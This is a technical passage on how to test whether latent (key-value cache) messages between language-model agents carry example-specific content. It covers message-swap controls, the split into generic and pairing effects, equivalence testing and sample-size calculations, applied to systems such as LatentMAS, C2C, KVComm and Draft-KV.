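The twenty joined states include the first one, so they contain at least as much information about the subject as the first state alone. A probe that put zero weight on the other nineteen would score about 89. The actual probe scored lower because it was trained on fewer than 200 questions, too few to identify the useful dimensions among some 82,000. Yang and colleagues instead describe the decline in the latent scores as information loss along the trajectory.

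The comparison with text does support the narrower conclusion that the later latent states did not repeat the subject in a form that a linear probe could use. The text probes had the same number of input dimensions and improved, presumably because the planner kept mentioning the subject. Training a separate probe on each of the twenty steps would show whether the subject fades gradually or disappears after the first step. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the information at each step, and they treat their explanation of why long chains of latent steps reduce accuracy as a hypothesis.

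An investigator can make a negative result more convincing by planting a signal in the messages and rerunning the whole procedure. To plant it, the investigator chooses a random direction and shifts the messages slightly along it for one value of the variable and in the opposite direction for the other. If the probe detects a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, its failure on the real messages makes a linear signal of that strength unlikely, but if it misses a shift of two standard deviations, its failure is only weak evidence that a signal is absent. Neither outcome rules out a pairing effect, since the receiver may rely on a property of the message that the investigator did not probe for.

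## Replacing a message with one from another example

A probe can show that a message contains a fact, but only an intervention can show whether the receiver benefits from it. The most informative intervention is to replace the message with one from another example. The receiver attempts the same example twice, once with the message from that example and once with the replacement. Everything else stays fixed, so apart from chance, any difference in accuracy comes from which message it received.

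### Building the swap

The investigator swaps the message after the sender has finished it and before the receiver uses it. The receiver's weights, prompt, decoding settings and scoring rule stay the same. In LatentMAS, this means replacing the cache rows the sender produced, but not the rows the receiver computes from its own prompt. The message must be the only route from sender to receiver. If the sender also passes text, as in HyLaT, the receiver still has the right information after the swap, so the test understates what the latent message contributes.

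Suppose there are $n$ examples and $m_i$ is the message for example $i$. The investigator chooses a permutation $\pi$ with no fixed point, so that $\pi(i) \neq i$ for every $i$, and gives example $i$ the message $m_{\pi(i)}$ from example $\pi(i)$, the *donor*. A random shuffle has no fixed point with probability close to $1/e$, or 37%, so finding such a permutation by reshuffling takes fewer than three tries on average.

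A permutation uses every message exactly once, so the matched and mismatched conditions contain the same set of messages. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) point out in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* that a difference between the conditions therefore cannot come from malformed or unusual messages, as it could with zeros or random numbers. Drawing donors with replacement would weaken this guarantee, since some messages would appear several times and others never.

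The guarantee covers the messages, but not their combination with prompts. A mismatched LatentMAS cache contains a different question from the one in the receiver's prompt. This never happens in normal use, and the conflict could itself lower accuracy.

An individual receiver may also get a much longer or shorter message than usual. Zhang and Emu therefore choose donors whose messages are about as long as the matched one. A simple way to do this is to sort the messages by length and give each example its neighbour's message. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) trimmed or padded the donors' caches when they tested LatentMAS. This is less satisfactory because the sender would not produce the altered messages.

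A donor example can also have the same correct answer as the receiver's example by chance. Suppose a message conveys only the letter of the correct option, the receiver always picks that letter, and each of four letters is equally likely to be correct. Accuracy is 100% with matched messages, 25% with messages from random donors, and 25% when the receiver guesses without a message. The generic effect is therefore 0 and the pairing effect is 75 points. If the investigator uses only donors with a different answer, mismatched accuracy falls to 0%, so the generic effect becomes −25 points and the pairing effect becomes 100 points.

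The different-answer rule prevents mismatched messages from pointing to the correct answer by chance, but it also makes every one of them point to a wrong answer. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to science questions in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. Accuracy was 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the matched message and 46.8% with a mismatched one. The generic effect, which is the difference between the mismatched and no-message results, was −25.8 points.

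The choice of donors also determines which content counts as specific to the example. If every donor comes from the same type of task as the example, the mismatched message still conveys the type correctly, and the pairing effect measures only finer detail. *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) matched donors in this way. Its system passes the sender's states through a third model, and the receiver gets a fixed instruction but never sees the question. The study replaced a growing share of the third model's output with states from another example in the same mathematical subject or of the same ALFWorld chore type.

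For Qwen receivers, average accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 22.7% with nothing replaced to 0.4% with everything replaced. On ALFWorld, where the receiver had to predict the next action, it fell from 30.4% to 7.5%. Chores of the same type often require the same action, which may explain the remaining accuracy.

Several checks can show whether the swap works as intended:

- With the message masked, swapping it must change nothing beyond numerical noise. A larger change means that the swap has altered something besides the message.
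- Using the matched message as its own replacement must leave the receiver's output unchanged. Otherwise the swapping code is doing damage, for example by shifting positions in the cache.
- With communication off, the system must reproduce the plain receiver. Wu and colleagues required the scores behind the next-token probabilities to agree exactly.
- The list of donors must include every example once and no example paired with itself.

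The first two come from Zhang and Emu, and the others come from Wu and colleagues. Zhang and Emu also count an answer as wrong if their software cannot parse it. Excluding these answers would hide any harm a message does by disrupting the receiver's output.

### Splitting the system effect

Let $u_i(m)$ be 1 if the receiver answers example $i$ correctly with message $m$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\varnothing$ stand for no message. Adding and subtracting the score with the mismatched message gives

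$$u_i(m_i) - u_i(\varnothing) = \big[u_i(m_{\pi(i)}) - u_i(\varnothing)\big] + \big[u_i(m_i) - u_i(m_{\pi(i)})\big].$$

The average of the left side over all examples is the system effect. The averages of the two brackets are the generic effect and the pairing effect. If each example has several donors, the investigator first averages $u_i(m_{\pi(i)})$ over them.

The mismatched score cancels out whatever its value, so the identity holds even if the presence of a message and its content do not contribute independently.

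### Changed predictions and better answers

Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the receiver's predictions under two messages changes with any shift in probability, so it can detect an influence with far fewer examples, but it does not show whether the influence helps.

Consider a receiver that chooses the more probable of two options. If replacing the message changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.063, but the receiver's answer stays the same. If the probabilities instead change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is only 0.0002, but the answer changes.

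Even when a message changes the receiver's answers, that is weak evidence that its content is useful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, studied receivers that could answer alone, with a helper's text message, or with a latent one. They calculated how often at least one of the three answers was correct, which is the accuracy of an oracle that always picks the right one. They then replaced the real messages with two inputs that had no bearing on the answer: the same question with its options in a different order, and a text message written for another question. After they matched the number of changed answers, these inputs reproduced a median of 76% of the oracle's gain over the receiver alone. Any disturbance that changes many answers will correct some wrong ones, and oracle accuracy counts those corrections but doesn't fall when right answers become wrong.

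Zhang and Emu distinguish changes in prediction from changes in accuracy. Their audit defines five measures from four message settings: no message, the matched message, a mismatched message, and a message that the receiver generates for itself.

| Measure (Zhang and Emu's name) | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and a fact about the sender, mainly whether its own answer is correct |
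| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the matched message and with none |
| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's predictions with the matched and a mismatched message |
| Content-attributable gain (the pairing effect) | Accuracy with the matched and a mismatched message |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the matched and the self-generated message |

The divergences were computed at the first token of the response and along a fixed reference answer. The first-token values differed by several orders of magnitude between runs and did not track accuracy. On MATH-500, messages raised accuracy even in runs where they barely changed the first-token prediction. On GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), large divergences did not reliably come with higher accuracy.

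### Zhang and Emu's audit of LatentMAS

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS with two sizes of the Qwen3 model, 40 latent steps and four mismatched messages per example. The receiver sampled its answers at random, so they repeated some experiments with different seeds.

| Benchmark and model | Examples × seeds | System effect | Generic effect | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
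| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

The system effect of −1.00 point in the first row hides two larger effects that nearly cancel. A mismatched message lowers the receiver's score by about six points compared with no message, and the correct message raises it by about five compared with a mismatched one. The 95% confidence intervals of both components exclude zero. The receiver is therefore sensitive to which message it gets, but it would do about as well with none.

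On MATH-500, the smaller model gained 15 points, or a net nine problems out of 60. More than half of this gain remained when the messages came from other problems. The interval for the pairing effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. Each of the 240 mismatched runs counts for 0.42 points, so the lower end of the interval is only one run above zero.

Studies with larger samples have found smaller pairing effects. Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B, using 500 examples and five seeds, and found effects of 1.52 points on GSM8K (90% interval 1.08 to 1.96) and 0.20 points on ARC-Challenge. Wu and colleagues also report positive effects on both benchmarks, but none above 0.60 points, which is at most one of their 200 GSM8K questions. All three audits point to a positive pairing effect on GSM8K for this model, but its size is uncertain and probably well below 5 points.

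The length limit on answers may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and Emu let the receiver reason at length but stopped it after 2,048 tokens. Wu and colleagues discarded one of their LatentMAS runs with the same limit because the limit cut answers short. Under a tight limit, a message can raise accuracy just by making the receiver finish sooner, whatever its content. Reporting how many answers hit the limit in each condition would show whether this happened.

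### Was a second agent necessary?

A positive pairing effect shows that content about the current example helps, but the receiver might have produced that content itself. Zhang and Emu test this with their self-generated message, which the receiver makes through the same interface and with the same amount of computation as the sender. The self-substitution gap then splits the pairing effect further:

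$$\text{pairing effect} = (\text{self-generated} - \text{mismatched}) + (\text{matched} - \text{self-generated}),$$

where each term in brackets is a difference in accuracy. Subtracting the self-substitution gap from the system effect gives the gain from the self-generated message over no message.

| Gain over no message (points) | Matched | Self-generated | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | +1.00 | −6.17 |
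| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +8.33 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | 0.00 | +8.13 |

On GSM8K, the self-generated message did slightly better than the sender's, although the interval for the difference includes zero. Pairing each message with its own example mattered, but there is no sign that a second agent was needed to produce the message.

The strangest result is in the last row, where the sender's message beat the self-generated one by 10 points, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the pairing effect is small. But the receiver's own message about the right problem brought no gain, while other agents' messages about the wrong problems brought 8.13 points. If the result is real, the gain probably comes from something all the senders' messages share, such as their role instructions, and not from their work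 on the problem. With 40 problems and one seed, 10 points is a net difference of four problems, so chance may have played a large part.

### Cache-to-Cache and its trained fuser

Training an interface gives a system another way to improve the receiver. For example, *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents C2C, a method for connecting different models. Both models read the question, but the sender writes nothing. A trained module called a fuser combines their key-value caches before the receiver starts to answer.

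The models may split text into different tokens and have different numbers of layers. The software therefore converts each of the receiver's tokens back to text, finds the sender's token that covers most of it, and pairs the layers from the last one backwards. If $C_n$ is the receiver's cache at layer $n$ and $C^S_{g(n)}$ is the sender's cache at the corresponding layer, the receiver continues with

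$$C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, C^S_{g(n)}\big).$$

The fuser $F_n$ joins the two caches, passes them through a projection and a fusion layer, and adjusts the weight of each attention head to suit the input. A learned gate then switches the fuser's addition on or off at that layer. Fu and colleagues freeze both language models and train only the fusers, on 500,000 general instruction-following examples, to make the correct response more probable.

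Because the fuser takes $C_n$ as an input, it can learn to improve the receiver's cache without using the sender's. It also has ample capacity to do so. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, the fusers have 478 million parameters and the receiver has 596 million.

Fu and colleagues tested C2C by replacing the sender with a second copy of the receiver, which has no knowledge that the receiver lacks. The copy reproduced 85% to 90% of C2C's gain on each of four benchmarks. Fine-tuning the receiver without any sender gave a smaller gain. They attribute C2C's remaining advantage of 0.75 to 2 points to a different model's different understanding. Because they trained a separate fuser for each version, the comparison cannot show whether a given fuser responds to the message it receives.

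Wu and colleagues replaced messages in the released version of C2C with ones from other examples. They also ran the fuser on five mismatched messages for each question and gave the receiver the mean of the five fused caches. Averaging keeps what the fuser adds regardless of the message and blurs what depends on the message.

| C2C accuracy (%) | No message | Matched | Mismatched | Average of five |
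|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 30.63 | 42.92 | 43.39 | 41.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 39.20 | 52.60 | 52.60 | 49.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.08 | 54.52 | 54.10 | 52.30 |

C2C raised accuracy by as much as 15.44 points, but its pairing effects on the three benchmarks were −0.47, 0.00 and 0.42 points. With the two LatentMAS tests included, the pairing effect was at most 0.60 points across the five combinations of method and benchmark.

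Wu and colleagues report that the averaged condition retains 93% to 96% of matched accuracy. This ratio overstates the averaged message's effect, because a receiver with no message already reaches 71% to 75% of matched accuracy. The averaged message retains 73% of the matched message's gain over no message on OpenBookQA, and 86% on the other two benchmarks.

The system effects, unlike the pairing effects, depend on how the investigator measures the receiver's performance when it works alone. Fu and colleagues report that it scores 35.53% alone on MMLU-Redux, which would make C2C's gain 7.39 points instead of 12.29.

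The pairing sometimes matters in C2C. Wu and colleagues also trained fusers with the published recipe, and one had a pairing effect of 2.80 points on OpenBookQA, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 5.20. Of the 20 intervals they report, 13 include zero. In other model pairs, the pairing effect reached almost 7 points on one benchmark, but C2C did worse than the receiver alone in most of those tests. The near-zero result for the released fuser therefore applies to that one trained system. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of example-specific content in a larger released C2C fuser, even when the receiver needed the sender's information.

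### What a generic effect can consist of

Interface training is the most likely source of C2C's generic effect. The fuser learned to adjust a receiver's cache from half a million examples, and much of that adjustment works with any sender message. Interface training cannot explain the generic effects in LatentMAS, which has no trained interface.

A cache in front of the receiver's prompt may instead act as a helpful prefix. In LatentMAS, even a mismatched cache contains instructions to plan or criticise, along with another problem of the same kind. A result from Fu and colleagues makes this plausible. When they put worked examples before a question, accuracy rose from 58.42% to 63.39%, and it was still 62.34% after they deleted the examples' part of the cache and kept only the question's. The examples had changed how the model represented the question.

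Extra computation can also contribute, but only some of it is generic. A message gives the receiver more positions to attend to and may prompt it to reason for longer, and these benefits can survive a swap. A swap removes the benefit of the sender's computation on the current question, because the mismatched message contains results from a different question. That benefit is therefore part of the pairing effect.

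A generic effect can also include real content. All messages from one benchmark may convey that the task is competition mathematics or that the answer should be a single letter. Suppose the tasks are chores, and knowing the type of chore adds 10 points and knowing the object adds another 5. Donors from other types of chore, which share neither fact, would give a pairing effect of 15 points. Donors from the same type of chore but with other objects would give a pairing effect of 5 points and a generic effect of 10. Zhang and Emu's framework also allows a control that uses messages from another benchmark, which would separate the effect of content common to one benchmark from the effect of any message.

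Disruption from the mismatched cache can outweigh all these benefits. The change of −6.17 points on GSM8K is a net effect, and the swap alone cannot show whether the cache gave the receiver wrong information about the problem or just interfered with its reasoning.

### Draft-KV, a channel with a large pairing effect

Wu and colleagues designed their own channel, Draft-KV, to make the sender's work on the current question matter. The sender first writes a draft answer. The software then collects the keys and values for the draft's tokens, but not the prompt's, at four of the sender's layers. At each of these layers, one linear map converts the keys to the receiver's format and another converts the values. The receiver reads the converted keys and values through an additional attention operation, separate from its own cache, and a learned gate on each head controls how much of the result to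 add. Both language models stay frozen. For most of the model pairs, the interface has about 1.05 million parameters, far fewer than a C2C fuser.

Training has three stages. The receiver learns to reconstruct a hidden text from the message alone, then to answer general requests with the help of the sender's drafts, and finally to answer science questions. In the last stage, the loss for each example is

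$$N^M + 0.1\,\max\big(0,\; N^D - N^R - 0.1\big),$$

where $N^M$, $N^D$ and $N^R$ are the average losses per token of the correct answer with the matched message, a mismatched message and no message. The second term is a guard. It takes effect when a mismatched message makes the correct answer noticeably less likely than no message does, and training then reduces that harm. Interlat's separation loss has no such limit.

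With Qwen3-8B as the sender and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 78.04% with matched messages, 36.40% with mismatched ones and 37.45% with none. The system effect (matched minus none) was 40.59 points, the sum of a pairing effect (matched minus mismatched) of 41.64 and a generic effect (mismatched minus none) of −1.05. The pairing effect was positive in all 35 combinations of models and benchmarks in which both models saw the same question. Across these combinations, the pairing effect averaged 25.65 points and the generic effect averaged −1.41.

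The results depended heavily on what the sender transmits. With a 1.7-billion-parameter sender, Wu and colleagues retrained the last two stages of the interface to use the keys and values of the prompt instead of those of the draft. On ARC-Challenge, the system effect fell from 43.43 to 9.73 points and the pairing effect from 45.90 to 0.17. With this change, the architecture behaved much like C2C, which also transmits only the sender's representation of the prompt.

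They also removed the guard and retrained the last stage. Matched accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 0.59 points, but the pairing effect rose from 45.90 to 47.02 because mismatched accuracy fell by more. A larger pairing effect therefore does not prove that communication improved. This problem was greater when each model held half of the evidence for a question. The pairing effect then averaged 13.49 points, but the gain over the receiver alone averaged only 2.51.

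Swapping messages also doesn't show whether their content is rich or very simple. The sender's draft ends with the option it has chosen, and the sender alone scores 75.04% on MMLU-Redux. Naming one of four options takes two bits, which would be enough to lift the receiver close to that score. The receiver scored 72.05% when given the same draft as text. Wu and colleagues trained the latent interface to use drafts but gave the receiver no such training for text, so the latent channel's higher score may not show, as they suggest, that it preserves information lost in text.

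They do have evidence that the receiver does more than copy the sender's answers. With the 1.7-billion-parameter sender, the receiver correctly answered 58 of the 241 ARC-Challenge questions that the sender got wrong, and missed only 10 of the 931 that the sender got right. Many of the corrections may come from the receiver's own knowledge, since the receiver answers 40.10% of the questions correctly without any message.

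## Reading a null result: does the receiver need the message?

When Wu and colleagues gave the released C2C fuser mismatched messages, accuracy hardly changed. The channel may deliver nothing specific to the example, or it may deliver a great deal that the receiver, which reads the same question, could work out by itself. Swapping messages on an ordinary benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

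A null result can mean that the channel doesn't work or that the receiver doesn't need the message. Cheng and colleagues distinguish these explanations by giving the sender facts that the receiver can get only from the message. If accuracy then rises well above chance, the channel works, and a null result elsewhere more likely means that the receiver didn't need the message.

### Four invented names and four invented words

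For each example, their software generates four statements such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The names and words are random strings of seven letters, so the model cannot have learned the pairs in training. The sender reads the statements. The receiver reads only a question, in which it must match one of the words to one of four names labelled A to D. Random guessing is right 25% of the time.

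The main control is an *irrelevant message*, which the sender produces after reading four statements that have the same format but cannot answer the question. Cheng and colleagues also tried mismatched messages and messages with every key and value set to zero. To check the task itself, they put the statements directly in the receiver's prompt.

With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly on each of three random seeds when it received matched messages. It did equally well when given the statements as text. With irrelevant messages, it averaged 122 correct answers, close to the 125 expected from guessing. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and phi-4 behaved similarly, and with matched messages they answered at least 498 questions correctly on every seed. Mistral-Nemo-12B got about 85% right with matched messages but was nearly perfect with text, so some information was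 lost in that relay.

With mismatched messages, Qwen3-8B got only about 55 answers right, far fewer than it would have by guessing, because the receiver often answered the wrong question. In about 64% of cases it chose the letter that was correct for the donor example, compared with 21% to 23% with irrelevant messages. The sender's cache covers the question as well as the statements, so a mismatched message contains another complete problem.

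The pairing effect is therefore 88.9 points, but about 13 of these come from mismatched messages misleading the receiver. The difference between matched and irrelevant messages, 75.7 points, is a better measure of what the private facts contribute.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with the statements written as a short paragraph. Matched messages again gave a perfect score, while irrelevant ones gave about 24 correct answers out of 500. This wider gap is partly an artefact, because the software could read an answer in only about a fifth of the outputs under irrelevant messages.

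In another version, the receiver got the correct statements as text along with a latent message. It answered every question correctly whether the message was matched, irrelevant or mismatched. The questions and messages were the same as before, but the pairing effect fell from 89 points to zero. A null result can therefore occur even when the message contains the whole answer. Because the score was already perfect, this comparison could not have revealed a small extra benefit from the matched message.

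### The same test on KVComm and C2C

Even when a receiver needs information, the channel may not supply it. Cheng and colleagues ran the test on two other systems, C2C and KVComm. *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) had already studied a sender that reads a document and a receiver that sees only a question about it. KVComm copies the sender's keys and values into the receiver only at selected layers, and the two models must share the same base architecture.

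To select them, the software runs a few calibration examples and measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the document at each layer $l$. It rescales this to a score $A_l$ between 0 and 1 and combines it with a preference for layers near a chosen depth $\mu$:

$$S_l = \alpha A_l + (1-\alpha)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(l-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The layers with the highest $S_l$ are used for every later question, and the number of layers sent greatly affects the score. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, Shi and colleagues report that a pair of 3-billion-parameter Llama models had an F1 score of 0.23 without a message, 0.46 with 30% of the layers and 0.65 with 70%. A pair of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models scored 0.13 without a message, 0.02 with 30% of the layers and 0.41 with 70%.

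Cheng and colleagues adapted KVComm to Qwen3-8B and used the 30% setting, which came to 11 of the 36 layers once they added the first layer. For C2C, they used a released fuser that connects Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. In both cases, the receiver answered at least 498 of the 500 questions correctly when it had the statements as text.

| Correct answers out of 500, mean of three seeds | Matched | Irrelevant | Mismatched | Zeroed |
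|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 500 | 122 | 55 | 9 |
| KVComm | 158 | 119 | 113 | 121 |
| C2C | 115 | 107 | 114 | 30 |

KVComm delivered some of the private facts, since its matched messages beat every control on every seed. A receiver that knew 9% of the answers and guessed the rest would also get about 158 right. Cheng and colleagues chose the layers using examples of this same task, which should have favoured KVComm. But a larger share of layers might do much better, given how badly the 30% setting worked for Shi and colleagues' Qwen pair.

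C2C showed no detectable transfer. The pairing effects on the three seeds were 2.0, 0.6 and −1.8 points, with a mean of 0.3 and a 90% confidence interval from about −3.0 to 3.5. This interval excludes an effect close to the size of the one in LatentMAS, but not an effect of two or three points. A version with the facts in prose also showed no clear effect, so the odd format of the statements probably doesn't explain the result. The cause may be the fuser's training, in which both models read the same text, so the fuser never had to convey facts that only the sender had.

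These results apply to one configuration of each system. They do not show that C2C's benchmark gains are spurious.

### From invented facts to real documents

Looking up a random string is a narrow test of communication, because the receiver can succeed by attending to the cached statements in the sender's prompt, without using anything the sender worked out. Cheng and colleagues also ran a variant of LatentMAS that discards the cached prompts and keeps only the newest latent steps. Accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both matched and mismatched messages, and only about 19% of outputs contained a readable answer. This is consistent with the receiver getting the facts from the cached prompt, although the damaged output format prevents a firm conclusion. The full system's perfect score is therefore evidence that a receiver can read the sender's prompt through the cache, but not that the latent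 steps convey the results of reasoning.

Wu and colleagues used more natural private information in their tests of Draft-KV. They randomly divided the passages needed to answer each HotpotQA question between the two models. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, the sender alone answered 35.21% of questions correctly and the receiver alone 32.28%. The receiver's accuracy rose to 42.48% with matched messages, which suggests it used evidence from both halves, and fell to 15.05% with mismatched messages.

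The receiver did better than either model alone in seven of fourteen combinations of models and benchmarks. With the smallest sender, matched messages reduced the receiver's HotpotQA score to 21.91%. A sender with private information is therefore useful only if it turns that information into a draft that helps the receiver.

### Testing whether an effect is negligible

Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that the pairing effect was close to zero on ordinary benchmarks. A non-significant result cannot show this because, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, the study may have been too small to detect a real effect. A study cannot prove that an effect is exactly zero, but it can reject effects large enough to matter.

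The usual method is called *two one-sided tests*. The investigator chooses a margin $\delta$ in advance, then tests whether the effect is above $-\delta$ and whether it is below $+\delta$. If $\bar d$ is the mean of $n$ measured differences and $s$ is their standard deviation, the test statistics are

$$t_1 = \frac{\bar d+\delta}{s/\sqrt n}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\bar d-\delta}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

The result counts as equivalent to zero if $t_1$ is large enough and $t_2$ is far enough below zero for both tests to reject their null hypotheses at the 5% level. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided and leaves 5% in its tail, for a total of 10%.

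For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, five seeds gave pairing effects of 0.4, 1.0, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.4 points. The mean is 0.00 and the standard error is 0.46. With five values, the 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors either way, or ±0.98 points. The interval is well inside the margin of 2.8 points that Cheng and colleagues set before seeing the results.

They chose 2.8 to match the average gain of 2.8% over text agents that Zou and colleagues report for LatentMAS. The choice is debatable because that figure compares latent messages with text, not matched messages with mismatched ones. The 2.8% may also be a relative improvement, since the differences from text in Zou and colleagues' main results for the sequential system average only about 1.5 percentage points.

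### Ordinary benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues tested one sender with one receiver, using 500 questions per benchmark and five seeds. MedQA consists of questions from US medical licensing exams. For some combinations, they also measured the receiver's accuracy with no message.

| Benchmark and model | No message (%) | Matched (%) | Mismatched (%) | Pairing effect, points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
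| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 92.36 | 90.76 | 89.24 | 1.52 (1.08 to 1.96) |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 93.04 | 93.68 | 93.68 | 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | – | 93.56 | 94.00 | −0.44 (−1.06 to 0.18) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 95.64 | 88.28 | 88.08 | 0.20 (−1.19 to 1.59) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 96.64 | 96.60 | 96.96 | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-14B | – | 96.40 | 96.44 | −0.04 (−0.66 to 0.58) |
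| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | 64.20 | 75.20 | 74.80 | 0.40 (−1.34 to 2.14) |
| GSM8K, Nemo-12B | – | 79.20 | 80.32 | −1.12 (−2.55 to 0.31) |
| ARC-Challenge, Nemo-12B | – | 13.44 | 14.32 | −0.88 (−2.74 to 0.98) |

All seven Qwen3 results pass the equivalence test with a margin of 2.8 points. Four would pass with a margin of 1.5 points. The result for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K is both significantly above zero and equivalent to zero at the 2.8-point margin, because the effect is real but small.

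Cheng and colleagues did not establish equivalence for Mistral-Nemo-12B, even though both of its intervals lie within the margin. They ran two tests on this model and corrected for the extra chance of a false positive. The correction required the smaller $p$-value to be below 0.025, but it was 0.033. The model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was also below chance, at about 14%, because many answers were unreadable and counted as wrong. Both effects are slightly negative, so neither result suggests that matched messages help.

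On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with a mismatched cache lowered it by 0.4. Zeros did 3.7 points worse than no message, so the zeros themselves do some damage. Another 10.6 points are the generic effect, the gain over no message that even a mismatched cache provides. An investigator who tried only zeros might have concluded that the content of the messages was important.

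Much of this gain may come from better-formatted answers. Without a message, 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers were unreadable, compared with 34 with the matched message. The receiver gave 275 more correct answers with the matched message than without one, so the gain would disappear if half of the 554 unreadable answers had been correct.

The null result on MedQA probably arises because the sender is the same model reading the same question, so it has little to add that the receiver could not compute itself. High receiver accuracy does not explain the result, because the receiver already answers nearly every question correctly on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge but not on MedQA.

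The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, which the models may have memorised, so Cheng and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with Qwen3-8B on 500 official test questions. They found a pairing effect of −0.64 points. They did not test code generation, where Zou and colleagues report some of their largest gains, such as 5.1 points over text for Qwen3-8B on MBPP+. MBPP+ has only 378 problems, and the design needs 500.

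The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of questions. Every seed used the same questions, sender messages and donors, and only the receiver's random sampling changed. A new set of questions could therefore give a somewhat different effect.

### How many examples a 3-point effect needs

The required sample depends on how often the matched and mismatched messages lead to different outcomes. Let $q$ be the share of examples on which the receiver is right with one message and wrong with the other, and let $\tau$ be the pairing effect as a proportion. The difference for one example is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is $q-\tau^2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, an investigator needs about

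$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{q-\tau^2}{\tau^2}$$

examples. To exclude effects of size $\delta$ or more when the true effect is zero, again with an 80% chance of success, the paired version of Lakens's formula gives

$$n = (1.645+1.28)^2\,\frac{q}{\delta^2}.$$

| Examples with different outcomes | Needed to detect 3 points | Needed to exclude 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 480 |
| 10% | 860 | 950 |
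| 20% | 1,740 | 1,900 |

For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, $q$ is probably about 9%, judging by the spread Cheng and colleagues found when they resampled their examples. At that value, detecting a 3-point effect would take about 780 questions, and excluding one would take about 860. At 90% accuracy, comparing the two average scores without pairing them by question would take about 1,600 questions in each condition. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors for such comparisons.

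Running the same questions again is only a partial substitute for adding new ones. Suppose the effect varies between questions with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and random sampling adds variance $\sigma_w^2$ to each run. With $n$ questions and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average effect is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nR}.$$

More runs reduce only the second term. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% below their true values.

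### Two estimates for the same model

These calculations help explain why Zhang and Emu found a pairing effect of 5.17 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, while Cheng and colleagues found 1.52. Even if all 300 of Zhang and Emu's runs (100 questions, three seeds) were independent, the standard error would be about 1.7 points with $q$ at 9%, and an estimate would have to exceed 3.4 points to be significant. If the true effect were 1.5 points, any significant estimate would be more than twice that size. Averaging over four mismatched messages, as Zhang and Emu did, reduces the error somewhat, but reusing the same questions across seeds increases it.

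Cheng and colleagues made 2,500 runs on 500 questions. When they resampled both the questions and the seeds, the 95% interval was 0.32 to 2.72 points. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes using equivalence tests to decide whether an earlier finding failed to replicate. By that reasoning, Cheng and colleagues can reject an effect as large as 5.17 points under their settings.

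However, Zhang and Emu matched donors by message length, while Cheng and colleagues took them from the same batch of twenty questions regardless of length. Zhang and Emu also limited answers to 2,048 tokens. If a mismatched problem makes the receiver reason for longer, this limit would cut off more of its answers and enlarge the pairing effect.

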